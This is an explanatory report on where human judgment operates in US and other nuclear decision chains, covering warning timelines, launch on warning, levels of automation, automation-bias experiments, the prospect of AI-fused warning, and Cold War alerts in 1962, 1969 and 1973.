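# Where human judgment operates across the stages of a nuclear use decision

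## The chain from a sensor reading to a nuclear launch

A nuclear decision chain is the sequence of steps by which a state detects a possible attack, assesses it, chooses a response and, if its leader gives the order, fires nuclear weapons. The United States has the fullest public record of its practice. Its steps are detection, attack assessment (judging whether a sensor signal is a real attack, and its size and aim), threat conferencing (formal calls that link command posts to evaluate a warning), option selection, authorization and execution. Decisions about how ready to keep the forces come before these steps. After any detonation, someone has to assess the damage and decide whether to continue.

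The chain ends with long-range missiles in underground silos, missiles aboard submarines, and bombers. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects them to the president. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let a president make informed and executable nuclear decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

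NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands. A launch that the president orders must always go through, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. Feaver (2017) gave senators an example in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Giving commanders the authority to fire in advance makes it harder for an enemy to paralyze the force with a first strike, but raises the risk that someone confused in battle uses a weapon.

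The Pentagon divides the work of NC3 into five functions:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and adversary forces and on events of interest.
- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute, terminate or disable.
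- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

Planning and force management happen every day, so much is already decided when a warning arrives, including which bombers carry weapons and which prepared strike options the president can choose from.

### Who stands at each stage

| Stage | Who acts in the United States | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Alert decisions | President, secretary of defense, senior commanders | How ready to make the forces, on intelligence that may come hours to months ahead |
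| Detection | Space Force crews who run satellites and radars | Whether a signal is a missile launch |
| Attack assessment | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command | Whether the missile threatens North America, and with what confidence |
| Threat conference | National Military Command Center, with officers and officials of rising rank | Whom to bring in, and whether to call the president |
| Option selection | President, with the head of Strategic Command and other advisers | Whether to respond, with what, or to wait |
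| Authorization | President, with the command center checking identity | Whether the order really comes from the president |
| Execution | Missile, submarine and bomber crews | Whether the message is valid |
| Post-attack assessment | President or successor, with the surviving command posts | What the attack destroyed, and whether to continue |

Infrared satellites detect a missile launch by the heat of its engine plume, and ground stations forward the data to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado Springs; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists study by Knight-Boyle, gives the clearest account of what follows. It draws on interviews with Robert Kehler, a retired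 general who led Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command first tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars should later detect the same missiles, satisfying the rule of dual phenomenology, that two kinds of sensor based on different physics should agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon command center brings in more and more senior people. Kehler and Weaver describe a graduated, formal process, though in a massive surprise attack the officer in charge, or the head of Strategic Command, would probably bring in the president at once.

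Strategic Command's warning team helps judge whether an attack is real, and its commander then briefs the president on how to respond. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs can advise, but the president alone decides. The Pentagon command center turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a coded order reportedly about 150 characters long. Launch crews compare its codes with codes from their own safes.

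### Thirty minutes, or fifteen

Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines closer to shore might take half that, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. To fire before they land, the United States would have to complete every step from sensor reading to launch within that time.

In the 30-minute case, satellites detect the launch almost immediately, and warning teams can give their commanders a first assessment within minutes. The president could get a call at that point, based on satellite data alone. Radars would confirm the missiles about ten minutes after launch, earlier or later depending on the launch site.

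The rest of the time budget comes from counting back from impact. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, allows a few seconds to authenticate the president, a couple of minutes to format and send the order, and a little more than a minute for the silo crews' checklist. By those figures, as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order. They would then have to climb clear of the incoming warheads. A 1975 RAND report, declassified and included in a National Security Archive (2019) collection, estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

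An order would therefore have to come by roughly minute 23. If the president joins once the radars have confirmed the attack, at about minute ten, that leaves at most 13 minutes, including the time needed to reach the president, connect the advisers and explain the options.

Estimates of how much time is left for the leader vary. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than ten minutes. Blair estimates that the briefing could shrink in some situations to as little as 30 seconds, followed by six minutes or less to deliberate and decide. Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates two to three minutes at best, because much of the half hour goes to establishing that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm. All of these estimates are reconstructions from procedures and exercises, since no president has ever faced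 a nuclear attack. They agree that the president would have only minutes, and that the exact time depends on how long the earlier stages take.

For a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight, the same subtraction leaves about eight minutes for everything from the first infrared signal to the president's final decision. That is too short for a ten-minute deliberation, even though radars would probably detect a missile from nearby waters sooner than one crossing the Arctic.

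Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) that tactical warning, meaning sensor evidence of an attack already launched, creates urgency either for the survival of the decision-maker or for the decision about how to respond. These deadlines can differ, because a submarine missile aimed at Washington could kill the president well before other warheads reached silos in the interior. In that case the first minutes may go to moving the president to safety while the conference continues over whatever link is available.

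### Launching on warning, or waiting for impact

This deadline exists only if the United States intends to fire before the incoming warheads arrive. Doing so is called launch on warning, though US documents often call it "launch under attack". The alternative is to ride out the attack, which means waiting for the detonations, finding out what they destroyed, and responding with what survives.

The military case for launching on warning is that a president who waits may have fewer forces to command and worse means of reaching them. Silos cannot move, so missiles still inside them when the warheads land may be lost, and the command network is also vulnerable. As early as 1968, a history by Strategic Air Command, the predecessor of Strategic Command, described firing on warning as "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silo fields. National Security Archive documents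 show that launch on warning and launch under attack entered the US war plan and official employment policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan, despite criticism from some insiders.

The case for waiting is that nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile after launch. A president who fires on a false alarm starts a nuclear war that could have been avoided by waiting to see whether anything landed. The country could still retaliate after waiting. According to Blair, submarines at sea can hold out for months, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. By Jeffrey Lewis's count, launching a missile takes two minutes from a silo and twelve from a submarine, but the longer time matters much less because a hidden submarine does not have to launch before the incoming warheads land.

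A president can launch on warning but is not obliged to. In 2013, President Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch on warning in its planning while keeping the ability to do it, as Brian McKeon, a former defense official, reminded the senators. A president might not feel free to decline, however. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that commanders in practice built a process that pushed the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived. In an earlier piece, Blair (2007) described the result as "going to war by checklist".

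According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the prompt option argue that a president can wait for more information, and that presidents and their advisers today would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack by Russia or anyone else. This is plausible when tensions are low, but less so during a war with a nuclear power, when the same signal would match what everyone already feared.

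Waiting does not remove all the pressure. Congress asked in its 2019 defense authorization act for a study of ways to give presidents more time. In that study, Chambers, Warden and colleagues worry about a launch on false warning. They also worry that after an adversary had used nuclear weapons, the United States would face pressure to respond quickly and might miscalculate.

### Who wakes whom

A nuclear launch can begin without a sensor reading. At the 2017 hearing, Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, asked senators to separate cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. The distinction has lasted because the chain differs between the two cases.

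When the military wakes the president, an attack is imminent or in progress, time is short, and the stages follow in the order already described. Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever the president ordered. Kehler told the committee that tactical warning put commanders into "a playbook, basically", made up of options that lawyers had vetted beforehand. The legal argument has therefore mostly taken place in peacetime, among people who did not know what the crisis would be.

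When the president contacts the military first, there may be no signal to detect or attack to assess. The chain starts with a political judgment and joins the usual sequence at the choice of options. Officers' questions then provide the scrutiny that the warning stages provide when the military detects a possible attack. Kehler said that if an order had skipped the normal process, he would have answered "I have a question about this" and declined to proceed until he had resolved it. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler conceded that he did not know exactly. Feaver expected that many people, including lawyers, would weigh in, and that the president could not carry out a strike by persuading one officer over the telephone.

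Blair, a former missile launch officer, put much less trust in this. Nobody on the call has a formal veto, and the Pentagon sends the order straight to the crews, so a countermanding message from Strategic Command would almost certainly come too late. If Blair is right, delaying an unprovoked order depends on a few people being willing to ask questions before the message goes out. The equipment works as fast for a first strike as for retaliation, except that submarines that received an order with no prior rise in alert would surface to confirm it, and bombers need about eight hours to come within range.

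Many of the likelier cases fall in between. McKeon described missiles on launchpads, with good intelligence that their owner meant to fire them at the United States. The military would wake the president because of strategic warning, meaning evidence that an adversary may be preparing to attack, and the president would consider whether to strike first. Kehler thought a president would most probably raise nuclear use during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed state. By then, days or weeks of intelligence briefings and force movements would have shaped what everyone in the conversation believed.

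### The judgments before the order

Some argue that the most important judgments in the chain come before the leader gives any order. A crew decides that a signal is a missile, a commander reports high confidence instead of medium, and an officer chooses to wake the president. Years earlier, planners decided which strikes would be on the list of options. Together, these judgments largely determine what seems to be happening and what the president can do about it. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, makes a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He treats the launch decision as the last step in a long process and warns that artificial intelligence in intelligence and support systems could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it. If the argument is right, automating the early stages matters more than who or what gives the final order.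 An obvious difficulty is that the president can still decline to act.

Governments have not settled which parts of the chain their promises of human control cover. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's choice, meaning that no machine can complete such an action without a person's approval. When President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in November 2024, they affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", a phrase that does not mention the steps that inform that decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear, as of November 2026, whether either country had taken any steps in line with that statement.

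The evidence for judging the argument is incomplete and mostly American. Feaver cautioned the senators that the subject is highly classified and that actual operations depend on details that outsiders can hardly assess with confidence. Most of what the public knows comes from retired officers, congressional testimony and declassified Cold War papers. Even basic information about other countries is limited. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe a Russian network that resembles the American one in age, scale and reliance on a single decision-maker, and a simpler Chinese system with less old hardware to replace. India and Pakistan give authority to collective bodies under their prime ministers, and Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division handles nuclear matters in practice. These descriptions do not show what a duty officer in Beijing or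 Islamabad would see on the screen, or how long that officer would have to decide whether to believe it.

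## Rating automation separately at each stage

Machines already do much of the work in the decision chain, but how much varies greatly by stage. Satellites detect missile launches without human prompting, while the president can give an order without machine authorization. Rating each stage separately is more useful than calling the whole chain "automated" or "human-controlled", which hides this difference.

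Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the usual framework for doing so. They divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions:

- Information acquisition: sensing and collecting data, as when a satellite registers the heat of a missile's engine.
- Information analysis: working out what the data mean, as when software combines several tracks to predict where a missile will land.
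- Decision and action selection: choosing what to do.
- Action implementation: doing it.

Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A hospital might let software diagnose a patient and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor, or do the reverse. Researchers often rate the degree of automation on a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea equipment.

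| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
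| 10 | Decides and acts with no reference to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for nuclear weapons. If the person does nothing, the machine goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. An action with a human in the loop must therefore be automated at level 5 or below.

The scale suits choices and actions better than sensing and analysis, where there may be no proposal to approve. For sensing and analysis, a rating near 1 can mean people gather or interpret the raw data themselves. A rating around 5 can mean software sorts and combines the data while people check the result against the originals. A rating near 10 can mean people receive only a conclusion.

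### Estimated ratings for the US chain

The ratings below are unofficial estimates based on public descriptions of the US system, and a specialist could reasonably change most of them by a point or two. The last column describes a hypothetical system that uses AI to combine warning data and summarize it for commanders.

| Stage | Function | Today (estimate) | With AI fusing and summarizing warnings (estimate) |
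|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Information acquisition | 8: sensors scan and report automatically | 8 to 9: AI might also select which other intelligence to attach |
| Attack assessment | Information analysis | 5: software combines the data, warning teams judge confidence | 8: AI drafts the judgment, warning teams review it |
| Threat conference | Information analysis | 2: people mostly report to one another by voice | 6: everyone on the call works from the same AI summary |
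| Option selection | Decision and action selection | 2: the president chooses from options that planners prepared | 2 to 4: higher if the summary points toward one option |
| Authorization | Decision and action selection | 1: the president decides | 1: no change |
| Execution | Action implementation | 5: machines carry the message and run the launch sequence once people act | 5: no change |

The table covers the sequence from the first sensor reading to launch. Alert decisions and damage assessment after a detonation each repeat all four functions with different information.

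Much of the evidence for today's ratings comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 officials, academics and other specialists. The United States already uses software that follows rules written by people, termed "classic AI" in the summary, to combine data from several command centers for tactical early warning. It is probably also exploring machine learning, but the participants could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind that writes text. They also noted that much of the nuclear command network is too old to run modern AI.

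The system could plausibly move toward the hypothetical column. The Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services has three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that AI belongs mainly to the middle part, which corresponds to information analysis, and that one of the plan's five priorities is to bring NC3 into the same scheme. Conventional forces have already gone a long way in this direction. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly relied on Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, in the war against Iran. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes.

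There is a reasonable case for doing the same with warnings. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), AI might reduce both false alarms and the chance of missing a real attack. The workshop participants mostly considered early warning a lower-risk use than planning, targeting and decision support, but they grew more concerned when discussing generative AI. They worried less about outputs that people could check without time pressure, which is not possible in attack assessment because a warning team has only minutes.

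### A human in the loop at the end

Attack assessment goes from 5 to 8 between the two columns, while authorization stays at 1. Both systems have a human in the loop, because no missile can be launched until the president gives an order and crews carry it out. In the second system, however, a machine would draft the assessment the president acts on, and the officers passing it on would all have read the same draft. If the draft were wrong, the president could still refuse to order a launch, but might have no reason to.

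The US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, already has a profile of this kind. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, rated its automation fairly high for gathering information, analyzing it and selecting a decision, and low only for carrying out the action, which a person controls.

The 2022 US commitment to a human in the loop covers the analysis as well as the launch, but it doesn't specify how much that person has to do. An officer could meet it by spending a minute comparing an AI summary with the radar tracks, or by only reading the summary and passing it on. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington nonprofit, warns that human control of the final decision may not be enough to prevent an AI mistake from leading to disaster, because people who often work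 with AI may stop monitoring it closely.

### What happens when the machine is wrong

That warning describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't alert them. A related effect is loss of situation awareness, in which people supervising an automated process lose track of its current state, as when a pilot stops noticing the altitude because the autopilot is holding it.

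Both effects also occur outside the military. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites pooled results from medicine in which wrong advice from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

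The size of the effect seems to depend on which function the machine performs. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment, published by Rovira and colleagues in 2007, in which participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and picked a friendly unit to engage it. Some got information automation, which listed possible pairings with distances and other facts, and had to choose for themselves. Others got decision automation, which gave them a ranked list of every pairing, the top three, or only the best one. The decision aid was right 80% of the time in one version and 60% in another.

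Decision automation helped more than information automation when the advice was correct, and it also made people faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds of decision automation but not with information automation. The drop was larger with the 80% aid than with the 60% aid, presumably because people who rarely saw a mistake had stopped looking for one.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo distinguish information aids from decision aids by what the person still has to do. An information aid keeps the raw data in view and leaves the person to weigh the options. A decision aid does the weighing and may stop people from thinking of options it has not listed. They recommend high automation for gathering and analyzing information, but only moderate automation for decisions that involve lethality or safety.

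This may be less reassuring for AI in attack assessment than it looks. Attack assessment counts as analysis in the model, but an AI summary that reads "attack likely, high confidence" might affect people more as a recommendation does. Unlike Rovira's list of distances, the summary gives a judgment of the evidence, and it may keep the raw tracks out of view. In a system with a prepared response to each kind of attack, a firm assessment also partly determines the response.

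### The meta-analysis

The broadest test of these ideas is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarized and defended their meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The degree of automation ("DOA" in the title) rises when a machine does more within a function, or when automation extends to later functions.

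Few of the experiments reported effect sizes that could be pooled directly, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 when the rankings are exactly opposite to +1 when they match.

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (average tau +0.51, 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34, nine experiments). It was also associated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29, eleven experiments). The team named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

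The drawbacks were greatest where automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, tau rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for work after a breakdown. The direction of the second figure agrees with Rovira's findings. But judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

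The meta-analysis also used "breakdown" to mean that the automation stopped and the person had to do the task by hand. In a warning center, the more dangerous failure is a system that keeps running and gives a plausible wrong answer, so nobody realizes it is time to take over.

Automating the early functions can produce this problem. In a simulated air traffic control task with 192 participants, one group had software that only highlighted aircraft on course to conflict, and another had software that resolved the conflicts. Each system failed once. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher in the highlighting group, apparently because they relied on the highlights to know where to look. When people had both kinds of software and only the conflict-resolving software failed, reliable highlighting helped them notice sooner. Together with the meta-analysis, this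 suggests that automating choices makes people worse at taking over when the system fails, and that automating detection can keep them from noticing that they need to.

### Critics of the model

Some specialists reject the whole approach. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that the military participants in one of those four were working outside their expertise. They found little sign in the four experiments that the degree of automation predicted performance, workload or situation awareness. They concluded that the model may work for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that nobody had shown it to work for complex jobs.

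They also doubted that a single scale of automation levels describes real equipment. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of the levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways that do not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

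*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews ran realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, with varying degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the reverse of the lumberjack prediction, and crews did no worse with more automation when something failed.

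Wickens and colleagues conceded that the original meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in realistic settings. They had five objections to the new experiment, of which the most important concerns what failed. In the simulator a valve in the plant failed to close, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Good software may well help people handle a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the software itself fails. The other objections were:

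- The measure of situation awareness tested whether crews knew which readings mattered, rather than what the readings were at that moment.
- The operators' own ratings of how automation affected them fitted the lumberjack pattern.
- With only eight crews in each test order, a real effect could have gone undetected.
- The experiment included no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

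In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. Wickens has defended the framework more generally, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simpler or more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can answer some doubts about its usefulness to designers.

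The objection about the valve seems right, and it limits what the simulator results can show about nuclear warning. A warning center resembles the power plant in having trained crews, complex equipment and written procedures, so findings from students may exaggerate the risk there. But the worry about AI in warning is that the support system itself will be wrong, and the simulator experiment did not test that. The criticism about ladders has less force here because the table above rates each stage separately and does not add up the ratings. The ratings can describe where machines do the work even if they predict crew performance poorly.

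### West Point cadets and the public

Most of this research involves civilians, and soldiers might behave differently. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

Participants identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the image might be obscured. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was sometimes wrong. The adviser was described either as extensively tested or as still being tested.

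The main comparison was limited to the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, and to cases in which the AI disagreed with the participant. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because they include cases in which the AI was right. A statistical model restricted to wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

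The opposite mistake was far more common. In about 45% of cases in both groups, participants stuck to their own answer when the AI was right. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Algorithm aversion can also be deadly. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the plane down.

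The cadets' advantage could have several causes. They had received training in AI and in military decisions, but they were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of training. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in between.

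Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it had not, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the tests resemble the conditions of use, but a nuclear warning system could be extensively tested without ever having encountered a real attack.

The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because every chance to reconsider came with a recommendation. Its results therefore do not cover cases in which a warning crew's system fails to flag an attack or to flag that its own data are suspect.

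### Rare and extreme events

Experiments on automation need many trials with known answers. Participants see the machine succeed and fail over an hour, and researchers count the mistakes. But no country has ever detected a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no real examples for testing a warning system's most important output.

Years of quiet operation are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. Suppose a system runs for ten years without a false alarm. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one false alarm every three years, at 95% confidence. Those ten years would not show how often the system misses attacks, since there would have been none to miss. The crews would also have watched the system work perfectly for a decade, the sort of experience that made people in the battlefield experiment stop checking.

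Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, has made a similar point about AI. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2025), he said he would expect an AI system to fail badly in a nuclear crisis because the situation would fall outside its training data. The system might also work well in peacetime and lead its users to trust it before it failed. General-purpose models now handle unfamiliar problems much better than they did then, which weakens the broad claim, but there are still no real attacks on which to test them.

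Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis, came closer than most studies to simulating the situation. In it, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 25 warning indicators and under two minutes to decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment they believed came from an AI trained on military data. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

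Of the people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI. A third group had seen the AI make one obvious mistake earlier, and 9.1% of them launched, about the same as with no AI.

These are survey answers, and most of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may come from trusting any confident adviser. Tao thinks real crises could produce either more bias or less. Leaders facing an actual nuclear war might be far more careful than the participants and more reluctant to use the weapons. But they would be under much greater stress and would have to absorb thousands of indicators instead of 25. Their trust might also rest on years of good results rather than the experiment's four rounds.

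The type of automation may also matter. Macnamara (2026) notes that early research on automation bias used simple rule-based systems, and suggests that people may be especially susceptible to AI because many AI systems mimic expert judgment. The West Point results are somewhat reassuring about trained users, but the participants worked alone on aircraft silhouettes. In a real warning, several people would confer, each partly relying on what the others had accepted. If they were all looking at the same AI summary, their agreement would add little evidence that they were right.

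Results from Tao's third group suggest a practical remedy of letting crews see their system fail badly during training. One staged failure undid the effect of three good results, but nobody knows whether it would do the same after ten years of good results.

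## Raising alert levels before any attack is detected

Governments decide how ready their nuclear forces should be before a satellite detects any missile launch. They base this decision on strategic warning, such as intelligence that an adversary is arming aircraft. The decision affects how officers interpret a launch signal and which weapons are available to respond.

An alert level is a standing set of instructions about readiness. The United States has five defense conditions, or DEFCONs, from 5 (normal peacetime readiness) to 1 (readiness for imminent war). The Soviet Union had four levels. In January 1983 its military added a separate condition for a surprise attack already in progress, which commanders could declare from any alert level and which required forces to disperse, take shelter and prepare to launch. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret review by the President's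 Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the change.

The rule of sole authority covers the use of nuclear weapons, not their readiness. The US defense secretary can raise the alert level through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and regional commanders have some freedom to raise the readiness of their own forces. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, expect that in every major nuclear power a national leader would probably have to approve any movement or brandishing of nuclear weapons. They list nuclear signaling as the first of five decisions a leader may face in a regional war, ahead of limited first use. However, officials ordered one of the best-known US alerts while the president was asleep.

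### What generating forces involves

Force generation means making more nuclear forces ready to fire. Silo missiles need little preparation because their crews are on duty around the clock. US bombers have not stood loaded on alert since 1991, so ground crews would have to bring weapons out of storage, load them and fuel the aircraft. The bombers might then fly to other airfields so that one attack could not hit them all. Submarines in port would have their maintenance cut short and go to sea. India and Pakistan reportedly store many of their warheads separately from their missiles, as China long did, so generation there starts with taking warheads out of storage and mounting them on the missiles.

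These steps take time, and in the early 1980s the Soviet military worked hard to shorten them. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board collected the following figures from US intelligence.

| Soviet force | Earlier readiness time | Later readiness time |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines on duty | 4 hours (before 1980) | 20 minutes (by 1985 at the latest) |
| Missile submarines under repair | 8 days | 48 hours (ordered in May 1981) |
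| Tactical missile brigades | A day or more (late 1970s) | 8 hours (1983) |

Some lower-level navy officials thought the new submarine times were unrealistic because they would strain maintenance. An October 1983 directive also gave aircraft crews at most 25 minutes to load one nuclear weapon and 40 minutes to load two.

The Soviet Union had reason to raise its alert levels quickly, because none of its long-range bombers stood ready for immediate takeoff and only 15 to 18 percent of its missile submarines were on patrol or on their way. But preparing faster also leaves an adversary less time to notice, and one that expects days of visible preparation may see only hours.

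### How an alert changes the later stages

A higher alert makes a warning easier to believe, because officers whose superiors have told them to expect an attack need less evidence to accept that one has begun. It also moves more weapons out of storage, and more people handle them while working faster than usual.

Some authority to fire may also pass downward if a government fears losing contact with its forces. Evidence from the early 1980s is mixed on whether alerts lead to this. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, may have hinted in print that he wanted such authority while a series of old and sick men led the country. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no sign that the General Staff received it. Fear of a surprise attack also moved authority upward in 1981, when Soviet leaders obtained a secret agreement that let them send Warsaw Pact forces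 to war without consulting their allies.

Finally, the adversary may see the alert and respond, which is often the purpose. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) documents how US leaders from 1948 to the 1970s almost routinely put forces on alert during crises to deter an opponent or support diplomacy.

### 1962, 1969 and 1973

The highest alert came during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 24, 1962, two days after US forces worldwide had gone to DEFCON 3, Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2. It kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air and sent many smaller bombers to civilian airports. President Kennedy and his advisers had chosen to raise readiness, but they did not control how it looked to Soviet leaders. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, addressed his bases over unencrypted radio, so Soviet listeners could understand him.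 Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis, later wrote that Power did this on his own initiative.

The political scientist Scott Sagan found another lapse in coordination between Washington and the bases. During the alert, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California put nuclear warheads on missiles in test silos. A missile then lifted off from the same base on October 26 in a long-planned test, apparently because nobody in Washington had thought to stop it. Soviet leaders also announced higher readiness, but they seem not to have raised their much smaller long-range force to a comparable level.

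In October 1969 the Nixon administration secretly raised the readiness of US nuclear forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not learn the purpose, and State Department historians with full access to the classified files could not explain it definitively. Scholars have inferred that Nixon wanted to show he would do whatever it took to end the Vietnam War. Soviet analysts had less information than the chairman and would have had to guess the alert's purpose.

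The United States raised its alert level in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East alone if the Americans would not act jointly. According to Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*, Nixon was reportedly indisposed, so Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, called a meeting of senior officials, and the alert level went to DEFCON 3. The officials may have had more than the letter in mind. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported from declassified CIA briefings that US intelligence suspected a Soviet ship of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. Bomber and missile bases went on short-notice alert, and, according to Air & Space Magazine's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear “Incoming!”*, the blast doors closed at NORAD's mountain headquarters. Two days later Nixon told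 reporters that he had ordered the alert.

According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, most Politburo members welcomed a suggestion to let Nixon cool down, not knowing that he had slept through the decision to raise the alert. They also had other reasons to stay calm. The General Staff had no plan to intervene in the war, and Brezhnev was due to speak at a "World Congress of Peaceloving Forces" that was about to open in Moscow with more than 3,000 delegates. The Soviet leaders' mistake about who had raised the alert did no harm because they had decided not to respond to it.

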